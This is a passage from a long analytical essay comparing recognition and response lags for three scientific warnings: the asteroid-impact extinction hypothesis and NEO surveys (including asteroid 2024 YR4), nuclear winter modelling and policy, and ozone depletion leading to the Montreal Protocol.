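The two estimates based on the clay share the Krakatoa figure and an assumed density, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears, although Alvarez and colleagues called their estimates independent. They proposed that the impact threw up about 60 times the asteroid's mass in crushed rock, and that the finest dust darkened the sky for several years, stopping photosynthesis and starving the animals that depended on it. Researchers soon applied the same idea to the smoke from a nuclear war. Alvarez's team admitted that nobody had found the crater, and that the last dinosaurs in New Mexico seemed to have outlived the plankton that died at Gubbio.

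Others had blamed impacts for extinctions before 1980. The palaeontologist Digby McLaren did so in 1970 for a much older extinction, and his colleagues ignored him. But 1980 is the better date for the early warning, because other laboratories could check the iridium evidence.

### Why the fossil specialists held out

From 1984 to 1994, the historian William Glen interviewed participants in the dispute. Summarizing his study in *Science Observed*, Glen (1994) gave several reasons for the hypothesis's cool reception. Earth scientists had learned uniformitarianism, the principle that slow, familiar processes explain the past, and an instant catastrophe contradicted it. The evidence came from trace-metal chemistry, which was unfamiliar to the people who had to judge it. The proposed cause seemed improbable, and most of those proposing it were outsiders.

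Training in gradual change may explain less of the resistance to the impact hypothesis than is usually claimed. In *'Off-Limits to No One'?*, a thesis on how vertebrate palaeontologists received the hypothesis, Brysse (2003) argues that the space programme and new work on craters were already weakening the principle of gradual change by 1980. Olsen (1986), in *Impact Theory*, wrote that most geologists had never denied a role for catastrophes. He thought the new claim was that impacts caused some of the most obvious patterns in the history of life.

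The vertebrate specialists also had their own evidence. In Montana, as much as three metres of rock separated the highest dinosaur fossil from the boundary, and William Clemens, a palaeontologist at Berkeley, thought the dinosaurs had declined gradually. This evidence was weak because dinosaur fossils are so rare that the highest one would probably lie well below the boundary even if every dinosaur had died on the same day. Dale Russell, one of the few dinosaur specialists who supported the impact theory, counted 311 skeletal fragments worldwide from the last nine million years of the Cretaceous.

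Critics had a better argument in the number of species that survived. J. David Archibald and Laurie Bryant calculated that about 53% of vertebrate species in eastern Montana had survived, which they thought was too many for the catastrophe that Alvarez and colleagues described. Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky then divided the species by habitat and found that 90% of those in fresh water had survived but only 12% of those on land. Animals in rivers can live on dead plant matter that washes in, so they could have survived a dark period that starved animals on land. Brysse points out that the acid rain after an impact should have harmed freshwater animals too, so their survival remains a puzzle.

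### What the specialists believed

In 1984 Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki surveyed 627 specialists, and published the results in *Geology* the next year. They questioned 172 subscribers to *Paleobiology* (about two-thirds of them palaeontologists), 82 American geophysicists, 118 British and 113 German palaeontologists, and 122 Polish and 20 Soviet geoscientists. Brysse pooled the answers and found that 16.4% thought an impact had caused the extinction, while 31.1% thought an impact had happened but something else had caused the extinction. Another 20.7% did not believe an impact had happened, and 10% did not believe there had been a mass extinction. More than a fifth chose none of these answers.

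Opinions differed by field and country. Most of the American geophysicists thought the impact caused the extinction, while most British palaeontologists and *Paleobiology* subscribers accepted that an impact had occurred but blamed the extinction on something else. Later polls were small and asked different questions, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trend.

| Poll | Respondents | Accepted an impact | Thought it caused the extinction |
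|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, all groups | 627 | 48% | 16% |
| 1984, palaeontologists and *Paleobiology* subscribers | 403 | 45% | 14% |
| 1985, meeting of vertebrate palaeontologists | 118 | 47% | 4% |
| 1996, palaeontologists at meetings of scientific societies | 12 | 100% | 50% |
| 2002–03, vertebrate palaeontologists (Brysse) | 25 | 92% | 20% (as sole cause) |

About 180 people at the 1985 meeting did not take part, and Brysse's 25 respondents were volunteers from an email list. Still, the belief that an impact occurred seems to have spread well before the belief that it caused the mass extinction.

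The biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected to this middle position because he was unwilling "to accept coincidence on that scale", as quoted in *K/T redux* (MacLeod 1996). If such asteroids arrive once in 100 million years, the chance of one landing in any given 100,000 years is about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who accepted the impact but thought it played no part in the extinction had to accept a coincidence of roughly that probability. The objection does not apply to people who thought the impact had finished off animals already in trouble, and 18 of Brysse's 25 respondents chose a combination of gradual causes and an impact.

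### The same evidence in different fields

Glen found that a scientist's field predicted his opinion of the impact theory fairly well, especially in narrow specialities. Planetary geologists, meteorite chemists and people who studied asteroids accepted the theory at once. Palaeontologists judged the event partly by what had happened to the fossils they studied. Vertebrate specialists were almost unanimous that the impact had not caused the extinction, while specialists in chalky plankton, which had nearly disappeared at the boundary, mostly thought it had.

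But the hypothesis a scientist had already chosen was a better predictor of how he would weigh evidence than his field was. Supporters of an impact and supporters of a volcanic cause applied different standards to the same data, and in talks and papers both sides nearly always left out contrary evidence or relied on obsolete data. In Bayesian terms, they disagreed about the likelihood ratio of each finding, so new findings did not necessarily bring their views closer. When evidence grew that species had died out in several steps, impact supporters first dismissed it and later proposed several impacts. A theory that can explain both a single extinction and a stepwise one gains little support from evidence of either.

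At a conference in 1988, a few scientists from the two sides agreed to collect samples together and have several specialists analyse them without knowing where in the rock each had come from. The two sides could have done this years earlier. Six analysts, including Asaro from the Alvarez team, measured the iridium from Gubbio, and their results ended the dispute over how it was distributed there, according to Ginsburg's *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies*.

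### Shocked quartz and the crater

In 1984 Bruce Bohor and his colleagues at the US Geological Survey reported shocked quartz from the boundary clay in Montana. The grains had sets of parallel planes running through them, damage that geologists knew from impact craters and nuclear test sites. Some supporters of a volcanic cause replied that violent eruptions might produce the same damage. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and his colleagues identified a buried crater about 180 km across at Chicxulub, on Mexico's Yucatán coast. The crater specialist Richard Grieve had told the Alvarez team in 1980 to expect one about 200 km across.

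The crater could have become part of the debate much sooner. RocketSTEM's *Special Topic* (2020) recounts that Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo began to detect the structure in surveys for the Mexican state oil company around the time of the 1980 paper. Most of the people looking for a crater did not learn of it for another decade. Similarly, several teams in the 1970s held data on babies' sleeping positions that no one else could use.

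Glen reported that by 1994 most Earth scientists were convinced that at least one impact had occurred at the boundary. The recognition lag for the impact itself was therefore 14 years or somewhat less, and the lag for the impact as the main cause of the extinction was nearer 30. EARTH Magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?* reports that in 2010 a large group of scientists re-examined the evidence and again found that the impact had probably caused the extinction, though a handful of sceptics remained. *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Mani, Erwin and Johnson, 2023) reports that most studies now agree, though some researchers think huge eruptions in India contributed.

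### A search that did not wait for the palaeontologists

The threat from asteroids today does not depend on what killed the dinosaurs. According to figures in Mani and colleagues, an asteroid 1 km wide, large enough that it might cause a global catastrophe, hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, a chance of 1 in 7,000 per century. For an asteroid 10 km wide, the chance is about 1 in a million per century. Astronomers could make such estimates by counting asteroids and craters, without evidence from fossils.

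The first major search for near-Earth objects began in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). At Congress's request, NASA held a workshop in 1991 and 1992 on how to speed up the work. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992) granted that a large impact was extremely unlikely in any given year, but argued that the consequences would be so catastrophic that a search was prudent. The plan called for six telescopes with mirrors 2 to 3 metres wide. NASA expected them to raise discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand a month, and to cut the time needed to find nearly all large asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years. An asteroid on a collision course would usually pass close to the Earth many times first, so there would probably be decades to respond, but a new comet would give far less warning.

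Nobody built the network planned in 1992. In May 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years, and it set up a programme to do so that summer. JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near Earth Objects* describes the goal as a request from Congress, so it was a weaker measure than a ban on asbestos. Other surveys searched for the objects, most of them with smaller telescopes than the 1992 plan called for. SpaceRef's *More on Spaceguard* (2000) reported that they had found 410 large objects by June 2000, about half the number needed. They reached the goal at the end of 2010, two and a half years late and 30 years after the Alvarez paper.

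The estimated risk fell as the catalogue grew, although the actual danger from the asteroids did not change. Before the search, every large asteroid was a possible threat, and the best available estimate was the average risk of 1 in 7,000 per century. Each time astronomers found that an asteroid's orbit was safe, they could subtract its share of that risk. They have now found more than 90% of the large asteroids, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. If the undiscovered ones are no more dangerous than the others were thought to be, the remaining risk is below about 1 in 70,000 per century, excluding comets.

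NASA's next goal is to find 90% of the objects wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. Mani and colleagues estimate that there are more than 25,000 of them and that astronomers find about 500 a year, so reaching the goal would take over 30 years at that pace. An infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should speed up the search, but in early 2025 NASA did not expect to launch it before September 2027.

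### What the Jupiter impact added

In July 1994, between NASA's proposal and its commitment, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter while astronomers watched. The impacts left dark marks, some as large as Earth. According to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, an official history, the collisions gave "significant impetus" to the search programme.

The comet impacts on Jupiter were poor evidence about the danger to the Earth. Jupiter is a far bigger target with much stronger gravity, so comets hit it far more often, and one more collision there should barely have changed an estimate of once in 700,000 years for the Earth. The more than 190 known impact structures on the Earth were better evidence. But the Chicxulub crater was buried and had formed 66 million years ago, whereas the comet broke up and hit a planet within living memory, on dates that astronomers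 had announced in advance, and anyone with a television could see the result.

The Jupiter impact was a triggering incident, but its influence is easy to overstate. Congress had asked for the NASA study before anyone discovered the comet, and the agency still took almost four years after the collisions to commit itself. The comet probably helped most by reviving a proposal that was already written. Something similar happened after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. In *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg link the explosion to growing concern about impacts, and in 2016 NASA formally took responsibility for defending the planet against them.

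### Asteroid 2024 YR4

By the time asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared, astronomers had dealt with one comparable alarm. In late 2004 the estimated chance that Apophis, about 375 metres wide, would hit the Earth reached almost 3%. A few days later astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery, and the recalculated orbit ruled out that impact.

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and observatories in the United States, Japan and Australia observed it within hours. The official announcement came 12 hours after the discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Three centres in Europe and the United States then calculated a small chance of impact in 2032. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first notice of a possible impact. The network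 and its partners had already agreed to warn governments about any object wider than about 10 metres with a chance of impact above 1%, so nobody had to debate whether the danger was serious enough. IAWN withdrew the warning less than four weeks later in its *Final Notification* (2025).

From 9 to 15 February, astronomers could not refine the estimated chance of impact because the asteroid was fading and the full moon made the sky too bright to see it. Some of the world's largest telescopes then observed it, and the estimate fell sharply within days.

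NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) puts the peak impact probability at 3.1%, only 0.3 percentage points above ESA's figure of 2.8%. The specialists whom Hoffman and Nitecki surveyed in 1984 also shared much of the same evidence, but they divided among four incompatible answers. The astronomers of 2025 had a shared method, supported by telescopes and a warning network, all of which had taken decades to build.

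Later observations with the James Webb Space Telescope showed that 2024 YR4 is 53 to 67 metres wide, according to NASA. This is too small for either of the agency's search goals. The observations also left a 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon in 2032. Telescopes on the ground could not have checked this until 2028, but Webb found the asteroid again in February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre and cannot hit the Earth in the next 100 years. They expect new surveys to find many more small asteroids that soon become too faint for telescopes on the ground, so a shortage of follow-up observations may delay future estimates.

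## Nuclear winter: quick attention and forty years of dispute

Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist, was modelling the dust from the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs when he and his colleagues realised that a nuclear war might darken the sky in a similar way. Other scientists were already studying the smoke from the fires such a war would start. The first paper on the smoke appeared in June 1982. Within two years, Americans had read about the idea in a magazine and Soviet scientists had testified about it at a forum in the US Senate. Scientists still disagree about how cold the climate would become after a nuclear war.

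### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away. Burning oil, plastics, asphalt and timber give off black soot, which absorbs sunlight, whereas ordinary dust mostly scatters it. Rain normally washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but a very large fire may push some of it into the stratosphere, the dry layer that starts about 10 km up, where particles can stay for years. The sun also heats the soot, which makes it rise further. The land below cools and gets less light and rain, so crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

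In 1975, a National Academy of Sciences panel studied how a nuclear war would affect the climate. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), the panel compared the dust with that of a large volcanic eruption and expected the effects to be within the normal variation of the climate. The Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen, who had been sampling smoke from forest fires in Brazil, worried that the panel had not fully accounted for smoke. In 1982, he and the American chemist John Birks made the first estimate of the smoke's effect. They thought it could block sunlight for weeks or longer and leave too little for photosynthesis over large areas. Some scientists had mentioned the danger before, but this calculation counts as the early warning.

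Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan then modelled the whole sequence from explosions to temperature changes. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983 and is known as TTAPS, after their initials. They calculated that many possible wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) could reduce average light to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. In the main case, a 5,000-megaton war, the land cooled to −23°C after three weeks and stayed below freezing for three months. Even 100 megatons exploded over large cities, less than 1% of the two superpowers' arsenals, might bring months of frost.

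A draft of the TTAPS paper had circulated since March 1983, and that August scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished their own study. The National Security Archive describes it in Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The Livermore team calculated that northern land would cool by 5–10°C on average and by up to 30°C in places, and judged this to be in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. They assumed that soot would leave the atmosphere at the usual rate. They knew this was wrong for an atmosphere full of hot smoke, but they had no better method.

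The Department of Defense had also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the Academy's panel finished in December 1984. The panel found severe climatic effects plausible and wanted every analysis of nuclear war to consider them, but it would not endorse any particular number. The scientists GAO interviewed, inside and outside government, most commonly agreed that a nuclear war would probably harm the climate, but that the severity and duration were uncertain. The recognition lag for the mechanism was therefore two to four years, though experts never reached the same agreement on the size of the effect.

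### Four doubtful numbers multiplied together

TTAPS calculated the smoke from burning cities roughly as follows:

smoke = area on fire × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × share that becomes smoke

Some weapons experts thought the result was ten times too high. Four overestimates of only 80% each would produce an error of that size, since 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is about 10.

The share of sunlight that passes straight through a smoke layer is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke. TTAPS gave an average τ above 2 for the 100-megaton attack. At τ = 2, about 14% of the light passes straight through. With a tenth of the smoke, 82% does. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature*, concluded that the published estimates for each factor varied so widely that one could predict either fairly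 minor or massive effects on the climate.

Critics also objected to the climate model. It represented height but not geography, used annual average temperatures, and treated the planet as either all land or all ocean, so no heat could flow from sea to land. It spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere at once, although real smoke would be patchy and let more light through. Researchers soon turned to three-dimensional models, which divided the Earth into boxes about the size of Colorado. The literature review *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense* reported that such models showed cooling of 15–25°C for a summer war and a few degrees for a winter war.

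In 1986 the climate scientists Thompson and Schneider argued in a widely read article that a nuclear war would cause something closer to a "nuclear fall" than a winter. The label made the threat sound much smaller. But crops can fail at temperatures well above −23°C, and the American Institute of Physics still describes the milder outcome as ruinous.

The TTAPS scientists revised their own figures in 1990. Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, changed several inputs by large amounts:

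| Input | Early estimate | 1990 estimate | Effect on the predicted cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber and some other fuels | First inventories | A half to a third as much | Less |
| Soot as a share of fuel burned | About 0.5% | Five to six times as much | More |
| Smoke or soot that rain removes at once | 25–50% | 10–25% | More |
| Climate model | Height only | Three dimensions, with seasons | Less |

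They now expected northern land to cool by an average of 10–20°C in midsummer, compared with 10–25°C in their original estimate, and said that the changes had largely cancelled out. This is only partly reassuring, because the estimate stayed similar after a fivefold change in one input only because other inputs moved the other way, and the next revision could shift it again.

The height of the smoke was harder to settle. TTAPS assumed that 5% of city fires would become firestorms and send smoke as high as 19 km. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, objected that the plumes over Dresden and Hamburg in the Second World War had not risen above 10 km. By 1990 Turco and colleagues expected most of the smoke to start out at about 4 to 6 km, with perhaps a tenth going straight into the stratosphere. They relied on the sun to lift more of it over the following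 days.

A critic who debated Sagan on television, writing for the Independent Institute, points out that smoke from the 1991 Kuwaiti oil fires rained out after a few days. This is evidence that a large amount of black smoke does not always rise high enough to escape rain. It is weaker evidence about cities, because burning wells are separate fires, whereas one 400-kiloton explosion could set 300 to 500 square kilometres alight.

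### Publicity before publication

*Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the paper. *Reason* reported that the organisers of a conference on nuclear winter had hired a public relations firm in April and that the campaign cost $100,000. While the paper was still in press, Sagan (1983) also argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. The scientists said openly that they hoped to promote arms control, which gave critics grounds to suspect that their policy goals had shaped the science.

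Sagan told people who wanted more certainty that a nuclear war is "an experiment that can be performed once, at most". The physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had a similar disagreement in 1939, while trying to find out whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

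Sagan's argument doesn't justify going public eight weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*, since nobody has suggested that waiting for publication would have made a war more likely. It is a much stronger argument against waiting for a settled estimate, which scientists still don't have. The campaign didn't bypass other scientists altogether, because the draft had been circulating for seven months and researchers at Livermore had already reached a broadly similar result.

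The 100-megaton figure was a worse mistake than the timing. Sagan used the idea of a threshold to argue for fewer than 1,000 warheads worldwide, a proposal that needed better support. The 100-megaton case in TTAPS put half as many explosions over cities as the 5,000-megaton case, but assumed twice as much fuel and more smoke from it. Most of the scientists GAO consulted questioned the threshold and thought that any real one would depend on the amount of smoke, which varies with the target, the weather and the season.

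### What leaders said and what governments did

President Reagan was talking about nuclear winter by February 1985. In an interview that Retro Report quotes, he said many reputable scientists believed that a nuclear war would have no victor because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". The following month NBC reported that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid.

In its own report to Congress that March, the Pentagon was much more guarded. It avoided the term "nuclear winter", judged the science too uncertain to justify a change of policy, and listed existing programmes as suitable responses, including Reagan's missile defence plan. Sagan wanted American and Soviet scientists to study the problem together. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, Richard Perle, a senior defence official, refused, saying that Soviet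 scientists tainted their findings with politics. Congress was dissatisfied with the Pentagon's report and ordered another.

A planning official for the Joint Chiefs of Staff told GAO that nuclear winter had led to no new guidance and that none was planned. Planners counted only the immediate blast damage when they assessed the consequences of hitting a target. Consultants had warned the Pentagon in 1985 that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival (Los Angeles Times, *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*). The civil defence agency still preferred to leave its policies alone until the science improved.

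The Soviet response is harder to judge. The Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) reports that Vladimir Alexandrov, a Soviet climate modeller, had worked on the problem using American supercomputers. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, led the group that testified in the Senate (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). But a US intelligence paper of December 1984 stated that the Soviet leaders' private views "are not known" (The Black Vault, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*).

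Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power three months later, gave the best-known testimony. In Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". He was speaking some 15 years after the events, while promoting an environmental cause, and he had other reasons to want disarmament. The historian Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, writes that the threat of nuclear disaster was an important stimulus for the new leaders. That fear was broader than nuclear winter, and people had held it long before 1982.

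The superpowers' later deep cuts in their arsenals are weak evidence that nuclear winter influenced policy, because the end of the Cold War explains them well enough. Target planning is a better test, because a government that believed in nuclear winter could have avoided burning cities without waiting for a treaty. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that the Pentagon's assessments still cover only the prompt military effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. Nuclear winter may have strengthened the resolve of leaders who already wanted disarmament, but there is no sign that it changed American war plans in forty years.

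### Modelling since 2007

Interest faded after the Cold War. In 2007 scientists at universities and civilian agencies began publishing on the subject again, using newer climate models and studying smaller wars. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet, though not enough to count as a nuclear winter. One study suggested that such a war would significantly reduce China's rice production for a decade. A war between the United States and Russia, even with their reduced arsenals, might make the Earth as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last ice age. The American Institute of Physics reports that in recent models a full-scale war kills perhaps half of humanity, and that hunger after a regional war kills many more people than the bombs do.

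Since 2017, scientists at the American weapons laboratories have also re-examined the question and cast doubt on these results. Ross attributes the split to institutional interests, since severe cooling would undermine the case for being able to strike first. The split does follow institutional lines, but that doesn't show which side is right, and university researchers have had political aims too. Livermore's 1983 study also shows that scientists at a weapons laboratory could reach an unwelcome answer.

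Congress asked for a new review, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The agency that oversees the weapons laboratories paid for it. The committee set out four scenarios for others to use, ranging from a single explosion to 2,000 warheads, twice the ceiling Sagan had proposed for the whole world, but did no modelling of its own. According to Ross, the studies it reviewed largely agreed that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but conflicted on whether that much soot would get there. The committee did not decide between them or estimate how much cooling each scenario would cause.

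In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to assess the effects of nuclear war, in the first UN study of this kind since 1988. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel, the United States abstained and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. Seven working groups are to examine existing papers and do other research. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* gives 2027 as the year of the report, and Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* gives autumn as the deadline.

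### Why more modelling has not settled it

Nobody can test the full prediction without a nuclear war, so scientists test parts of it on smaller events. Sagan and his colleagues checked their method against volcanic eruptions and found that it gave about the right cooling, usually a fraction of a degree. Smoke from a forest fire in Alberta in 1950 reached western Europe and measurably lowered temperatures for several days. However, volcanoes produce little soot, and forests burn differently from cities. Evidence from old city fires is also uncertain, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

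Agreement among climate models only partly resolves the dispute, because models that start from the same assumed amount of soot cannot show whether that amount is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university scientist gives an 80% chance that enough soot would reach the stratosphere, and a weapons scientist gives 10%. Both think severe cooling would follow in 70% of such cases, so they put the overall risk at 56% and 7%. Better climate models then persuade both to raise the 70% to 95%. Their estimates of the overall risk become 76% and 9.5%, which are further apart than before, although both scientists accepted the same evidence.

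Researchers could measure some of the quantities they disagree about. The National Academies called for better maps of the fuel in cities, measurements of the smoke from urban fires, and comparisons in which different teams run their models on the same inputs. Joint tests of this kind helped in the dispute over the iridium at Gubbio. But Ross reports that the weapons laboratories do not collaborate with the university groups, which learn of the laboratories' work through conferences and publications.

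Other inputs will stay uncertain however good the fire research becomes, because no experiment can establish which cities an enemy would attack and in what season, or whether surviving governments would share food.

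## The ozone layer: a treaty before the science was settled

About a decade before Paul Crutzen estimated the smoke from a nuclear war, he and others warned that nitrogen compounds from human activities could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. If all of it were brought down to ground level, it would form a layer only about 3 mm deep. Chemists soon identified a bigger threat, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Governments agreed to binding worldwide limits 13 years later, while scientists were still arguing about how much ozone the gases would destroy.

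### Two reactions that repeat

The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers liked because they hardly react with anything. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on what eventually happens to them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not remove them. The lower atmosphere contained roughly as much of the two main CFCs as industry had ever made.

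That was about five years' production at the rate of the time. Molina and Rowland calculated that a molecule would last 40 to 150 years, so the gases would keep accumulating until the air held several decades' worth of production. Even if production never grew, concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their early-1970s level. American output had been growing by 8.7% a year, which doubles it in just over eight years.

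CFCs break up only when they drift above most of the ozone. The ultraviolet light that can split them has a wavelength below about 220 nanometres, and hardly any light below 290 nanometres reaches the ground, as a diagram in Rowland (2006) shows. At a height of 25 to 35 km this light knocks chlorine atoms (Cl) off the molecules, and two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which forms O₂ and releases the chlorine. The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule, and one atom can destroy thousands before some other reaction stops it.

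To judge the scale, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with the exhaust of high-flying aircraft. Other scientists had estimated that nitric oxide from such aircraft, released at a given rate, would remove 6% of the world's ozone. CFC production at the 1972 level would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as there were nitric oxide molecules in that estimate. The slower of the two reactions in the ozone-destroying cycle is also six times faster with chlorine monoxide than with nitrogen dioxide.

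The paper also included two cautions that later proved important. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, so any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after people observed it. The calculations covered only reactions between gases, because scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaves on the surface of solid or liquid particles.

### Forecasts fell while diplomats talked

A US government task force concluded in 1975 that CFCs were a legitimate cause for concern, and that restrictions seemed necessary unless new evidence removed that concern. Some consumers had already begun to boycott spray cans. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and Canada and a few Nordic countries took similar steps. But the gases were still widely used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulation, foams and cleaning solvents, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ozone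 Layer Depletion*.

Meanwhile the US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its forecast of the eventual loss of ozone.

| Academy report | Forecast loss | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | US aerosol ban, 1978 |
| 1979 | 16.5% | No new global measure |
| March 1982 | 5–9% | Treaty talks had begun in January |
| February 1984 | 2–4% | Vienna Convention, March 1985 |

The 1979 panel expected half of the loss within 30 years. According to Jacobs (1980), *New assessments of ozone depletion*, a British government report from about the same time called such estimates doubtful because scientists understood too little. Experts from many countries had met in Washington in 1977 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which published the proceedings as *The ozone layer* (1979). In November 1979 UNEP's ozone committee considered both the American and British reports.

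The forecast then fell by a factor of four to eight in five years, largely because chemists had remeasured the reaction rates. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, emphasises these swings and adds that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase, presumably because other gases such as methane would offset the effect of the CFCs.

A reader of the 1984 report had good reason to worry less, but not to treat 2–4% as the full range of possibilities. The estimate had risen from 7.5% to 16.5% and then fallen to 3% in eight years, so it could easily change again. All the forecasts also left out reactions on particles, so comparing them could not reveal an error there.

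The diplomats kept negotiating and in March 1985 signed the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to do research and exchange information. They could not agree on limits for CFCs, but they agreed to resume talks on a binding protocol and aimed to finish it in 1987.

### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later, in May 1985, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted this. The team had at first suspected a faulty instrument and held back the data. That August NASA showed satellite images of the same hole, which was about the size of the continental United States.

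The models had left out the chemistry that caused the ozone hole. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles free chlorine from harmless compounds, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, describes this process in its account of the latest hole.

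In 1986 CFCs were one of three proposed explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. Some scientists thought that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, and others that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. The theories were easy to test because they made different predictions. The solar theory predicted high levels of nitrogen oxides, while the CFC theory predicted high levels of chlorine monoxide. Researchers at an Antarctic base that year found low nitrogen oxides and high chlorine monoxide. In August and September 1987 a NASA aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and recorded chlorine monoxide at more than a hundred times the normal level. On the flight of 16 September, ozone dropped almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose.

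On the same day in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The delegates could not have seen the aircraft's results. An international panel organised by NASA reviewed all the evidence and concluded in March 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes.

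The response lag in the ozone case depends on what experts had to accept. By 1976 most of them agreed that CFCs would destroy some ozone, a recognition lag of about two years, and the first national bans followed two years later. They did not accept that CFCs were already doing serious damage until 1988, almost 14 years after the early warning. Measured from 1988, the response lag is negative, because the treaty came six months earlier and the American ban ten years earlier. The 1988 date is more useful for judging whether governments can act on a forecast, because it shows that they acted before experts accepted that serious damage was under way, whereas most asbestos laws came after doctors had counted the victims.

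### Testing the explanations

People who want to copy the Montreal Protocol have offered many reasons for its success. Several of these are conditions that hardly changed between 1974 and 1987, so they may explain why a treaty was possible but not why it came when it did.

The small number of producers is one such condition. In early 1989 fifteen companies from around the world could pay for a joint study of the safety of CFC substitutes. Negotiators find it much easier to monitor a few chemical companies than millions of users. But producers were also few in 1979, when the forecast ozone loss was at its highest, and no treaty followed.

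Fear of skin cancer has the same weakness as an explanation. In 1982 the Academy estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer, a figure the Los Angeles Times (1986) was still reporting four years later. At that rate, a 16.5% loss would mean roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and a 2–4% loss between 24,000 and 120,000. If fear had set the pace, governments would have moved fastest around 1980 and slowed down by 1984. The fear does fit the consumer boycotts and aerosol bans of the 1970s. It also gave people in rich countries a personal reason to care. Nuclear winter perhaps did not, since it would happen only if a war had already started.

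In the 1970s, spray-can manufacturers could already switch to other propellants or hand pumps, which probably explains why the first bans covered only aerosols. Refrigeration and many solvents still had no finished replacement in 1987, and the fifteen companies began their joint safety study more than a year after the treaty was signed. The treaty helped to create the substitutes that people often credit for it, because it guaranteed a market for them.

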